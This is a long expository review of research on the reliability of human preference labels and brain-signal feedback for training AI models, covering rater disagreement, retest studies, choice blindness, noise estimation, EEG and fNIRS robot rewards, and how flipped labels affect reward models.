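Recordings of the discussions suggest why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. The schedule allowed 90 minutes' reading and 60 minutes' discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, as a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out. More time might have prevented the misreadings. It is unknown whether even an afternoon with each proposal would have led the experts to agree,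 but it probably would not have resolved their differences about what matters.

### Asking the same person again

Two people may disagree because they want different things, or because each would answer differently on another day. Asking the same person again is the direct way to tell which, but very few studies of preference labels do it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on assistants that use remembered facts about a user, tested whether people's preferences stay the same over time. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of the remaining 32% may not be reversals, because participants could also call the answers "about the same".

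If we ignore those ties and assume that all the pairs were equally hard, 68% agreement implies that each label had a 20% chance of differing from that person's usual choice (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the pairs varied in difficulty, the average chance could be as high as 32%. Either way, much of the noise in these labels would remain even if one person had rated the whole dataset.

Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, though it is in the direction the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Because of this gap, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

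Two other studies report more stable judgements. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where scientists compare AI answers to questions about research literature. The experts judged 400 examples from four fields again after at least two weeks, and their preferences stayed stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were rather than which they preferred. Their ratings were also highly stable after a substantial delay, even when the two answers appeared in reverse order.

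Dsouza and Kovatchev's study includes a partial retest, because each student both rated and compared the same answers. A student's ratings agreed with their own direct choice 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two different students' direct choices. But full reversals were less common within one student than between two (12% against 19%), and kappa was higher (0.50 against 0.40). The change of format probably caused some of the inconsistency within students, and two equal ratings counted as a tie even if the student had a slight preference.

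The 68% from the memory study and the 63% to 76% from the early papers come from tasks too different to show whether people disagree with themselves about as much as with each other. Finding out would take a study that measured both kinds of agreement on the same pairs, with far more than ten people.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two existing datasets for inconsistency. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

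Their first measure counts how often one person's scores differed by at least 15 points on two very similar prompts. For PRISM, the main text reports 136 such cases among 683 pairs, or 20%, while an appendix reports 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The measure compares prompts and ignores the answers, so neither figure is a retest rate. Of the 136 cases, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the others, the person was scoring two different answers to the same question and had good reason to score them differently.

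Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which a person rated the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores that differed by 15 points or more. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, a term from opinion research for answers that people give without having an opinion. We can't say how common such swings are without knowing how many other repeats got matching scores.

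PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it contains three pairs of prompts that, in the researchers' judgement, make the same request in different words. Across 281 cases, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Two of these pairs neatly separate random from systematic error:

- Two questions about reverse-engineering an app for security research had average scores of 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some went up and others went down, so averaging removed the differences.
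- Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. Here the wording shifted the average itself, and more raters would not close the gap.

The abstract also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. These figures depend on another definition of inconsistency. For each rater, the researchers calculated the variance of scores on prompts that shared a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided it by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme were no more alike than scores picked at random. The researchers then split the raters in half at the median ratio.

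The half with low ratios rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that, between 6 and 7 points.

For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the published percentage may combine them. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

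Removing the high-ratio raters changes verdicts because those raters are also the lenient ones. Without them, prompts that were just under the threshold cross it and become "harmful". Removing half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts, so researchers need to compare the two counts before attributing the changes to inconsistency.

A deeper problem is that a perfectly reliable rater can have a high ratio. Suppose one theme has five prompts, from fairly harmful to extremely harmful, and another has five harmless ones. A strict rater gives 100 to the first five and 0 to the rest. These scores don't vary within the first theme, so the ratio is 0. A lenient rater gives 100 only to the two worst prompts and 0 to the other eight. These scores vary more within the first theme than they would in a random selection from all ten, so the ratio is above 1. Both raters might repeat every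 score exactly a month later. This effect could partly explain the strong correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between high ratios and leniency.

The paper presents convincing evidence that some scores are close to arbitrary and that wording matters, but it doesn't establish that unreliable raters caused the verdicts to change.

### The swapped answers that nobody noticed

Wu tested the stability of preferences with a different method, which psychologists first used on photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, 200 in all, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, compared with 87% in the original experiment with faces. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported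 none of their four swaps.

The experiment tests whether people notice a substitution. It doesn't directly show that their preferences are unstable, because nobody had to choose again. The substitution was also hard to notice, because the page showed one answer alone, without the label A or B, and the participants had seen both texts only briefly. A person could have a firm preference and still not remember which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had preferred.

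Some participants also seem to have noticed more than they reported. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had not objected to any of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some written explanations fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they still held their first preference.

Other explanations are harder to attribute to trust or politeness. One participant had picked a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. People with a clear opinion of the two answers would surely do this less often, so weak preferences probably play some part. Wu also cites experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. Repeating the comparison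 after each swap would show whether this also happens when people choose between AI answers.

The experiment undermines the common safeguard of asking raters to explain their choices, because someone who clicks the wrong button may then write a sensible justification for it. But the 91% doesn't measure how often labels are flipped in ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps the answers and the dataset records the first click.

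### Noise rates estimated by algorithms

Repeated labelling is expensive, so some researchers use software to estimate the share of wrong labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier confidently contradicts. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of human-written Reddit responses. It flagged only 3.6% in HelpSteer, which people also labelled, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, which an AI model labelled.

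These are error rates only if the classifier is right whenever it contradicts a label. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that has learned nothing will contradict about half of them, however accurate the labels are. The 48% for SHP could therefore mean that nearly half of its labels are wrong, or that the classifier could hardly predict them.

Comparisons create a further problem. Pan and colleagues model each answer separately and not as one of a pair, so a correct label can look like an error when a good answer loses to a better one. This would happen even if every comparison in a dataset were correct, both answers in each pair came at random from the same range of quality, and the classifier knew each answer's exact quality but had no information about the other answer in the pair. An answer at the 70th percentile would win 70% of the time, so predicting a win for it would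 be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all percentiles, the best possible predictions would contradict 25% of these correct labels. Cleanlab would flag fewer than that, since it looks for confident contradictions. But if the two answers in a pair are usually of similar quality, as they may well be in HH-RLHF, an answer's own quality is a weaker predictor of whether it won, and the contradictions rise towards 50%.

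Human agreement offers a rough check on the algorithm's 39% estimate. If researchers and annotators are equally noisy, the noise-ceiling bounds for 63% agreement imply that between 25% and 37% of labels differ from what most raters would choose, a range just below the estimate. At 37%, however, all of these differences are on pairs that split people evenly, where neither label is wrong.

A low rate of flagged labels does not show that the labels are good. If a rater always prefers the longer answer, their labels are easy to predict, so Cleanlab would flag almost none of them.

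### Which judgements are more reliable?

People agree most when the items differ clearly and the question is concrete. They agree less on which of two similar chatbot answers is better, and least on the merits of research proposals. The order of the rows below is only approximate because the results use different statistics.

| Judgement | Raters and items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for AI responses (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*) | 9 raters, 300 responses | Average correlation between two raters 0.967 |
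| Similarity of two answers (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*) | Pairs of raters, five-point scale | Within one point 78% to 84% of the time |
| Quality of one answer (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 33 raters, 1,440 answers | Within one point 72% of the time |
| Better of two answers, same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 10 raters, 75 comparisons | Same choice 68% of the time |
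| Better of two answers, different people (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 33 raters, 720 pairs | Same verdict 59% of the time, ties allowed |
| Better of two research proposals, before discussion (Baig, Joren and Benton) | 10 raters, 135 proposals | Same choice 53% of the time |

The first row comes from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of AI judges against human ratings. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, but this is the reliability of the average of all nine raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of nine raters who correlate 0.967 with each other should have a reliability of 0.996. Even 0.967 is unusually high compared with the other rows. A set that mixes excellent answers with obvious failures could produce a correlation that high even if the raters were not unusually careful.

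Raw agreement can also be high because most responses get the same score. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers, three trained employees scored each response, and all three agreed 81% of the time. The study used raw agreement because chance-corrected statistics behave badly when scores are this lopsided, but chance alone can then produce agreement of about 80%. The employees matched a more expert team on 91% of a checked sample, though lopsided scores could raise that figure too.

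Raters seem to have some idea of which of their judgements will hold up, though the two results that suggest this come from ten people. The safety researchers agreed more when they were very confident, at least after discussion, and people in the memory study more often repeated a choice they had called "much better".

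## How reliable are brain signals, and what has training on them achieved?

People who compare two chatbot answers have to click on one, even if they have no preference. Some researchers hope to learn more by also recording the brain. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that everything people write or choose begins as brain activity, so recordings could contain information that never shows in behaviour. One proposal in the paper, *reinforcement learning from human brain*, would add brain signals to the training step that now relies on ratings. The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company.

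Even if the brain contains such information, a model can learn only from a recording, and recording adds noise. Some researchers use these recordings to train a model to predict how the brain responds to a story or film. Others use software to detect a person's reaction to a robot in the recordings and turn it into a reward.

### What the recordings measure

An fMRI scanner takes an image every second or two, but the changes in blood oxygen that it tracks lag several seconds behind the brain activity. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) analysed podcast experiments in which each voxel was 2.6 millimetres wide, large enough to hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. Head movements, breathing and heartbeat add noise, and the signal drifts during a scan.

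Some of this noise can make a model look better than it is. Antonello and colleagues found that the response in some voxels rises or falls gradually over the first minute or so of each scan. A language model's internal activity also reflects how much of the story it has received, so predictions based on that activity can follow the drift. This inflated measured performance by up to 20% in places, so the researchers dropped the first 100 seconds of each test story. The drift violates the assumption behind noise ceilings that errors are unrelated to the model's input.

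EEG detects voltage changes within milliseconds, but the skull weakens and blurs them, so each electrode picks up a mixture from many brain areas. Blinks and jaw movements can produce larger voltages than the brain does. Researchers often average many trials to get a clear response, but a system that has to react to a single robot action can't do that.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. The equipment fits in a headband and tolerates movement better than EEG, but the light reaches only the outer part of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), the signal lagged 5 to 7 seconds behind events. Movement still adds noise, as does blood flow in the scalp, and signals differ widely between people.

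### How well can a model predict the brain?

Antonello and colleagues used brain recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They gave the same stories to language models and used linear regression to predict each voxel's response from each model's internal activity. Each tenfold increase in the number of training stories raised prediction performance by 122%. Making the language model ten times larger raised it by only 4.4%, and the gains from larger models stopped at about 30 billion parameters.

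The researchers suspect that the regression had too little data for its number of inputs. They gave it the model's activity at four time delays to allow for the slow blood response, so the 66-billion-parameter model supplied 36,864 inputs per voxel. Each voxel had only about 33,000 data points.

They estimated the noise ceiling from a story that each person had heard ten times. Predictions were close to the ceiling in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex, but well below it in the angular gyrus, which many researchers link to meaning. The brain maps included any voxel with a ceiling above 0.35 for the average of the ten hearings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a voxel at that threshold has a reliability of 0.014 for a single hearing, so its response to one hearing is almost entirely noise.

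Two years later, a Meta AI team built a model that uses a film's pictures, sound and transcript to predict the average activity in each of 1,000 brain regions. The team trained it on four people from a dataset with over 80 hours of fMRI per person (*TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025). The model came first among more than 260 teams in a brain-prediction competition. Its predictions correlated 0.32 with responses to a new season of *Friends*, the series that made up most of its training data. The correlation averaged 0.21 on six unfamiliar films and programmes, and was 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

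To find out how much of the shortfall was noise, the team used two films that each person had watched twice. Dividing by the noise ceiling estimated from those repeat viewings gave a normalised correlation of 0.54. Squaring this gives the share of explainable variance, roughly 30%, though the team describes it as 54%.

The ceiling may also be too high, which would instead understate the model's performance. The paper's formula gives the ceiling for an average of two viewings, but the team seems to have scored the model against single viewings, which are noisier. A raw score of about 0.31 and a normalised score of 0.54 imply a ceiling of 0.57, which in turn implies a correlation of only about 0.20 between the two viewings. The ceiling for one viewing would then be √0.20, or 0.45. That would raise the normalised correlation to about 0.7 and the explained share to about half. These figures are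 rough because they treat averages over 1,000 regions as if they came from a single region.

On these figures, only about a fifth of the variance in a region's response repeats when the person watches a second time. Some of the rest may be real brain activity that changed because the viewer already knew the plot. Even so, predictions improved as d'Ascoli and colleagues added recordings, with no sign of a plateau. One model trained on all four people also did slightly better than separate models for each person (0.31 against 0.29).

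### Does brain-tuning teach a model anything specific to humans?

*Brain-tuning* uses recordings to change the AI model itself. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) further trained two small speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, to predict fMRI responses to radio stories. Three people supplied the training data, about 16 hours each. The researchers updated each model on each person's responses separately, which worked better than training it to predict the average response.

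*Brain alignment* is how well a fresh linear regression can predict a person's voxels from a model's internal activity. For people whose recordings weren't used in the tuning, the tuned models needed about a fifth as much data as the original models to reach the same alignment. With all the data, the tuned models' alignment was up to 50% higher. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data from a new person as a model tuned on three.

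The paper describes dividing each correlation by the explainable variance, which would again omit the square root. The percentage gain in any one voxel would still be correct, because the scores before and after tuning are divided by the same ceiling.

These gains might have come from the additional training on speech rather than from the brain responses. To test this, Moussa and Toneva trained a copy of the speech model on the same stories with its original objective, predicting hidden segments of audio, and its alignment didn't improve. They trained another copy to predict the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model, instead of the brain responses. Its alignment rose at first, then levelled off, and always stayed below that of the brain-tuned models.

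The speech models therefore learned something about brain responses from the recordings that they did not learn from Llama 2's activity. Some of it may be specific to three people's brains, because this comparison covers only the people who supplied the training data.

Developers would care more about performance on other tasks, where the brain recordings had no clear advantage. Brain-tuning made the models better at identifying speech sounds and at sorting sentences into three phonetic types. (The paper calls such tasks semantic, though both are about sound.) But with the most training data, the brain-tuned models only matched the copy trained on activity from Llama 2, which is far cheaper to collect than fMRI and is the same every time.

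Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, took the opposite approach and removed brain alignment from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. They added a component to predict fMRI responses from each model's internal activity, then trained the model to make those predictions fail. They also kept training the model on word prediction to preserve its general language ability. They trained control models the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images, so there was no real link between text and brain for the training to remove.

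The researchers tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. Overall, the models that had lost their alignment did significantly worse than the controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings (p = 0.055). With the other set, where the procedure had removed less of the alignment, the effect was inconsistent. When the researchers averaged over all the models, no single area of language showed a significant difference.

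Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need brain alignment to be good at language. The shuffled control makes it unlikely that the deletion procedure alone lowered the models' scores, but the result has a simpler explanation than a special role for the brain. The brain areas in the study respond to grammar and meaning, so the parts of a model that predict them probably encode grammar and meaning too. Deleting those parts would lower scores on language tests even if the model had learned everything in them from text. Researchers could test this explanation by deleting whatever predicts another language model's activity. If that lowered scores as much, the original result would be little evidence about the brain.

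They also trained models to increase alignment, and these beat the shuffled controls in every setting. But the controls had been trained to make brain prediction fail, while the tuned models had not, so the two groups differed in more than their brain data. The comparison with the original models matters more to a developer, and in that comparison the tuned models did better in most settings and worse in some.

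These experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. There is also little evidence about the behaviour that matters most for AI safety. An early attempt to tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions produced no benefit, perhaps because there was too little data.

### Rewarding a robot with EEG

When people see a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it to help train a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to reach past obstacles, pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The EEG came from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other eleven. It estimates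 the probability p that the person perceived an error, and the robot's reward is:

reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The task reward depends only on success and collisions, so a robot that rarely succeeds gets little guidance from it. The second term gives feedback at every step, and α sets its weight.

With the task reward alone, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. With α at 0.3 it succeeded in 37%, but with α at 0.5 in only 14%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies the noise in the EEG and makes the robot too cautious. The results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 32 to 45 percentage points around these averages. The 37% is also the best result from five weights, and picking the best tends to exaggerate the benefit. With α at 0.3, the robot learned faster than the baseline with nearly all twelve people's recordings, including some whose decoders were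 only moderately accurate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same approach, reports decoding accuracies of 70% to 90% for most people. In the last third of training, the robot succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward and in none with the task reward alone. With a detailed, hand-designed reward, it succeeded in 54%. Feedback from less accurate decoders again seemed to help. The highest weight tried in the thesis (0.7) worked best, but in the paper anything above 0.3 did worse. The reward formulas and training lengths differed, so neither weight can be assumed to suit another task.

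A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated robot. The system replayed old recordings, so each new action had to be paired with one. If the researchers chose recordings based on whether the new action was a mistake, then a computer rule had already classified the action, and the EEG only added noise to that classification. Kim and colleagues describe streaming the recordings in sequence. If that sequence was unrelated to the robot's actions, the reward contained no information about them, and the improvement must have some other cause. Repeating the training with shuffled recordings would show whether the brain responses mattered.

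### Rewarding a robot with fNIRS

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues tested how accurately fNIRS can show whether an agent is performing well. They recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. The average F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.67 for telling good performance from bad (guessing would give 0.50) and 0.46 for three levels of performance (guessing would give 0.33).

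Those decoders had trained on other data from the same people. On new people, the two-level scores were 0.44 to 0.54, which is about chance. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores only to 0.52 to 0.57.

The contrast was even sharper for models that predicted the exact size of the agent's error, which explained about 80% of the variance for people in the training set but failed on new people. Overlap in the data may partly explain the gap. Each example covered 5 to 7 seconds, and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring examples shared most of their signal. If the researchers split the examples at random between training and testing, a model could score well by matching test examples to near-copies in the training data.

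*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it in place. The baseline robot learned from the same recorded robot movements without the brain signal. Adding the decoder's outputs to the reward made almost no difference. Adding them to the robot's *Q-values*, its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring, made it learn faster. This gain shrank when the researchers randomly flipped some of the outputs, as expected if the outputs were causing it.

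The results for weak decoders are less convincing. Three-level decoders, with F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.50, still beat the baseline in most tests with people who had only watched the robot. But when the researchers set the noise to 0.5, each two-level verdict had an even chance of being flipped and so contained no information, yet performance fell only to the level of the three-level decoders. If training on these random verdicts still beat the baseline, some of the three-level decoders' advantage must come from something other than brain signals.

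The decoder's training labels also recorded how good each action was according to a near-optimal control program, not what viewers thought of the robot. The 2026 paper acknowledges that viewers may have judged the actions differently. The robot could have learned from those labels directly, without the noise from a headband. Brain signals would be more useful where no program can supply the answer, such as in judging the quality of a chatbot's reply, but neither fNIRS study tested such a case.

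### An hour in the scanner and an hour of rating

Supporters of brain-tuning hope it will make AI safer. A rating shows only the outcome of a judgement, while a brain recording might also show how the person reached it. A model that learned this process might behave more like a person in unfamiliar situations. Because the recordings are so noisy, supporters expect to need at least tens of hours from each person, and ideally hundreds. Donoso regards the amount needed as unknown. To justify that much recording, brain data would have to reveal something that people can't express through behaviour, or provide information more cheaply than behaviour does.

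One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10. The best rates for decoding brain recordings are about 7 bits per second for text from fMRI and less than 0.1 for fNIRS. An hour at the fMRI rate yields about 25,000 bits, while a rater who compares one pair of answers a minute supplies at most 60 bits in the same time.

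The scanner's lead over the rater is misleading because its 25,000 bits identify words, which developers can get far more cheaply from a keyboard. The rater's 60 bits are about which answer is better.

Error-related potentials are a fairer comparison, since they do reflect a judgement. If mistakes and correct actions are equally common, a decoder provides 0.12 bits per action at 70% accuracy, 0.28 at 80% and 0.53 at 90%. Button presses that were right 98% of the time would provide 0.86 bits each. EEG could still be worthwhile if people can watch a robot for much longer than they can keep pressing buttons, or if they can't press buttons at all.

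If a preference label has a 20% chance of differing from the person's usual choice, as the three-day retest suggested, it also provides only 0.28 bits. An EEG decoder that detects a robot's mistakes with 80% accuracy is therefore about as informative per judgement as a click to choose between two chatbot answers. But spotting a robot's mistake is probably much easier than choosing between answers, and none of these experiments tried to read such a preference from the brain.

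## Does random error in the labels cap what a model can learn?

Random error in the training labels slows learning down, but it doesn't limit what a model can eventually learn. Suppose many raters score one chatbot answer, and a model has to predict their ratings with a single number. If training minimises the average squared error, that error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

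A model can't change the variance of the rating errors, so its best prediction is the average rating, which is the true score. If that variance is 1.0, a model that predicts every true score exactly will still have an average squared error of 1.0 against the ratings.

Most datasets have only one or a few ratings per answer, but the errors can still cancel across similar answers, as they do across essays of the same quality. In ordinary linear regression with p adjustable weights and n ratings, noise adds roughly p × Var(E)/n to the squared error of the predictions. With 1,000 weights and an error variance of 1.0, noise adds about 0.1 after 10,000 ratings and 0.01 after 100,000.

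The argument requires independent errors that average zero for every kind of answer, enough data, and a model flexible enough to represent the true scores. If raters share a taste for long answers, their errors on those answers won't average zero. Nor will errors at the ends of a rating scale. Raters can only err downwards on an answer that deserves 7 out of 7, so its average rating might be 6.8, and the model will learn that score. This does little harm if the answer still ranks above the others. A flexible model with too little data may also memorise individual errors.

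### What a flipped label costs

For preference pairs, write the label as +1 if the person should prefer answer A and −1 if they should prefer B. If labels flip at random with probability e, the expected label for a pair where A is better is:

(1 − e) × (+1) + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

With a flip rate of 30%, the expected label falls from 1 to 0.4, which is still positive, so a model with enough data will learn that A is better. At 50% the expected label is zero and there is nothing to learn. Above 50% the model learns the opposite of the truth.

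A weaker signal takes more data to detect. The random error in an average of n labels is about 1/√n. If the signal shrinks to 1 − 2e times its former size, the random error has to shrink by the same factor, so n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Expected label | Data needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
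| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

These multiples are a rule of thumb that assumes no single feature of an answer predicts even the correct labels well, which is usually true of chatbot answers. At the 20% flip rate that the three-day retest suggested, 100,000 labels are worth about 36,000 correct ones, and at a 45% flip rate they are worth 1,000.

Flips from separate sources combine by multiplying their factors. If 15% of the labels in a dataset are already wrong and someone flips a random 30% of all labels, the expected label is scaled by 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. The combined flip rate is 36% rather than 45% because some of the new flips correct earlier mistakes.

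### Why margins shrink before rankings change

Random label flips shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores at much lower flip rates than those that change the order of the scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 3 higher than its rival's should win 95% of comparisons. If 30% of labels flip, it wins only 68%, and the reward gap that best fits that rate is 0.76. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37. The best-fitting gap can't exceed 0.85 for any pair, because no answer can win more than 70% of the time.

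Both answers that had the higher reward still have it. Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair has the higher reward, so it hardly changes until the gaps are so small that chance errors in the rewards can reverse them, which happens first on close pairs.

Wu, who also ran the experiment with the swapped answers, tested how flipped labels affect reward models. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

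Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% by 2.5 points, and swapping 30% by 4.5. Swapping 50% lowered it by 17.4 points, to chance. The average margin between the preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for Gemma, when about 33% were.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that small reward gaps halve at a swap rate of 25%, and that larger gaps halve at lower rates (15% for a gap of 3). DeBERTa's results fit the formula, but Gemma's gaps shrank more slowly than it predicts as the swap rate rose. Something else must also affect the size of Gemma's rewards, perhaps that it was trained on the data only once.

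The drops in accuracy are small partly because HH-RLHF's test labels also contain errors, which hide part of any decline. If a random quarter of the test labels were wrong, a real drop of 9 points would show up as 4.5. The size of the dataset may also keep the drops small. By the rule of thumb, 160,800 pairs with 30% swapped are equivalent to about 26,000 unswapped ones, which may be enough to learn most of what these models can learn from HH-RLHF. Training a model on 26,000 unswapped pairs would test this.

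Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of the labels swapped, the DeBERTa models' predictions reversed on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals may not be due to the swaps, since two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

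With half the labels swapped, the rewards tended to be higher for longer answers (a rank correlation of 0.39). The labels contained no information at that point, so this tendency must have come from the original language model or the training procedure.

### Swaps aimed at close pairs, and best-of-n

Wu also trained models after swapping labels chosen by margin instead of at random. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa's predictions reversed on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, and 23% of DeBERTa's predictions reversed, not much more than the 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

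These swaps reverse every label in the chosen group, so they aren't random error. The result is still the opposite of what the averaging argument suggests. Suppose people pick the better answer 55% of the time on close pairs. Reversing those labels lowers the rate to 45%, which removes little that a model could have learned. On clear pairs, reversal might lower it from 95% to 5%, which should teach the model to prefer bad answers.

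Wu concludes that mistakes on ambiguous pairs do the most damage. If so, this matters a great deal, because people probably make most of their mistakes there. But the finding needs an explanation before anyone relies on it, and the first thing to check is how Wu ranked the training pairs by margin.

Wu's last test used *best-of-n* selection, in which a system draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Wu drew 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select one answer per prompt, and scored the selected answers with the model trained on unswapped labels. When this same model was also used for selection, the selected answers scored 0.335 higher than randomly selected ones. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and was effectively zero at 50%.

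Using the same model as chooser and judge makes the unswapped labels look as good as possible. The test shows how far the other models' choices departed from that model's, but it is weaker evidence of how much worse people would find the answers.

Every reward model, including the one trained with half the labels swapped, gave its own choices higher scores as n increased. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of four. A developer who tracked only that score would therefore see what looked like steady improvement.

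### When raters also say how much better an answer is

Some datasets record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a reward model for such labels, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The model learns how large a reward gap corresponds to each step on the scale.

To test it against noise, they altered between 25% and 100% of the labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 8,700 training pairs. In one version, they replaced each altered label with a random one from the seven, and in the other, they moved it one step up or down with equal probability. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of whether reward models prefer the better answer.

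| Labels altered | Accuracy after random replacement | Accuracy after one-step shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing a label at random does less damage than flipping it, because a random label favours the right answer three times in seven, favours the wrong one equally often, and is otherwise a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of them, and shrinks the expected label as much as flipping 25% would. Replacing three quarters is equivalent to flipping 37.5%, which leaves the dataset about as informative as 540 unaltered pairs. If a model still reaches 72% after that, much of its performance probably comes from the language model it started from.

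The one-step shifts go up as often as down, so they are almost pure random error, and averaging alone could explain the result. Afsharrad and colleagues instead call the shifts systematic and suggest that the learned steps absorb the bias. The shifts also never reverse a preference, since a label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. The accuracies in that column don't fall steadily as the noise increases, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. To test systematic error, the researchers would have to move every label in the same direction.

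### A theory of noisy preferences

Some methods, such as the best-known one, direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) worked out how flipped labels affect a family of these methods.

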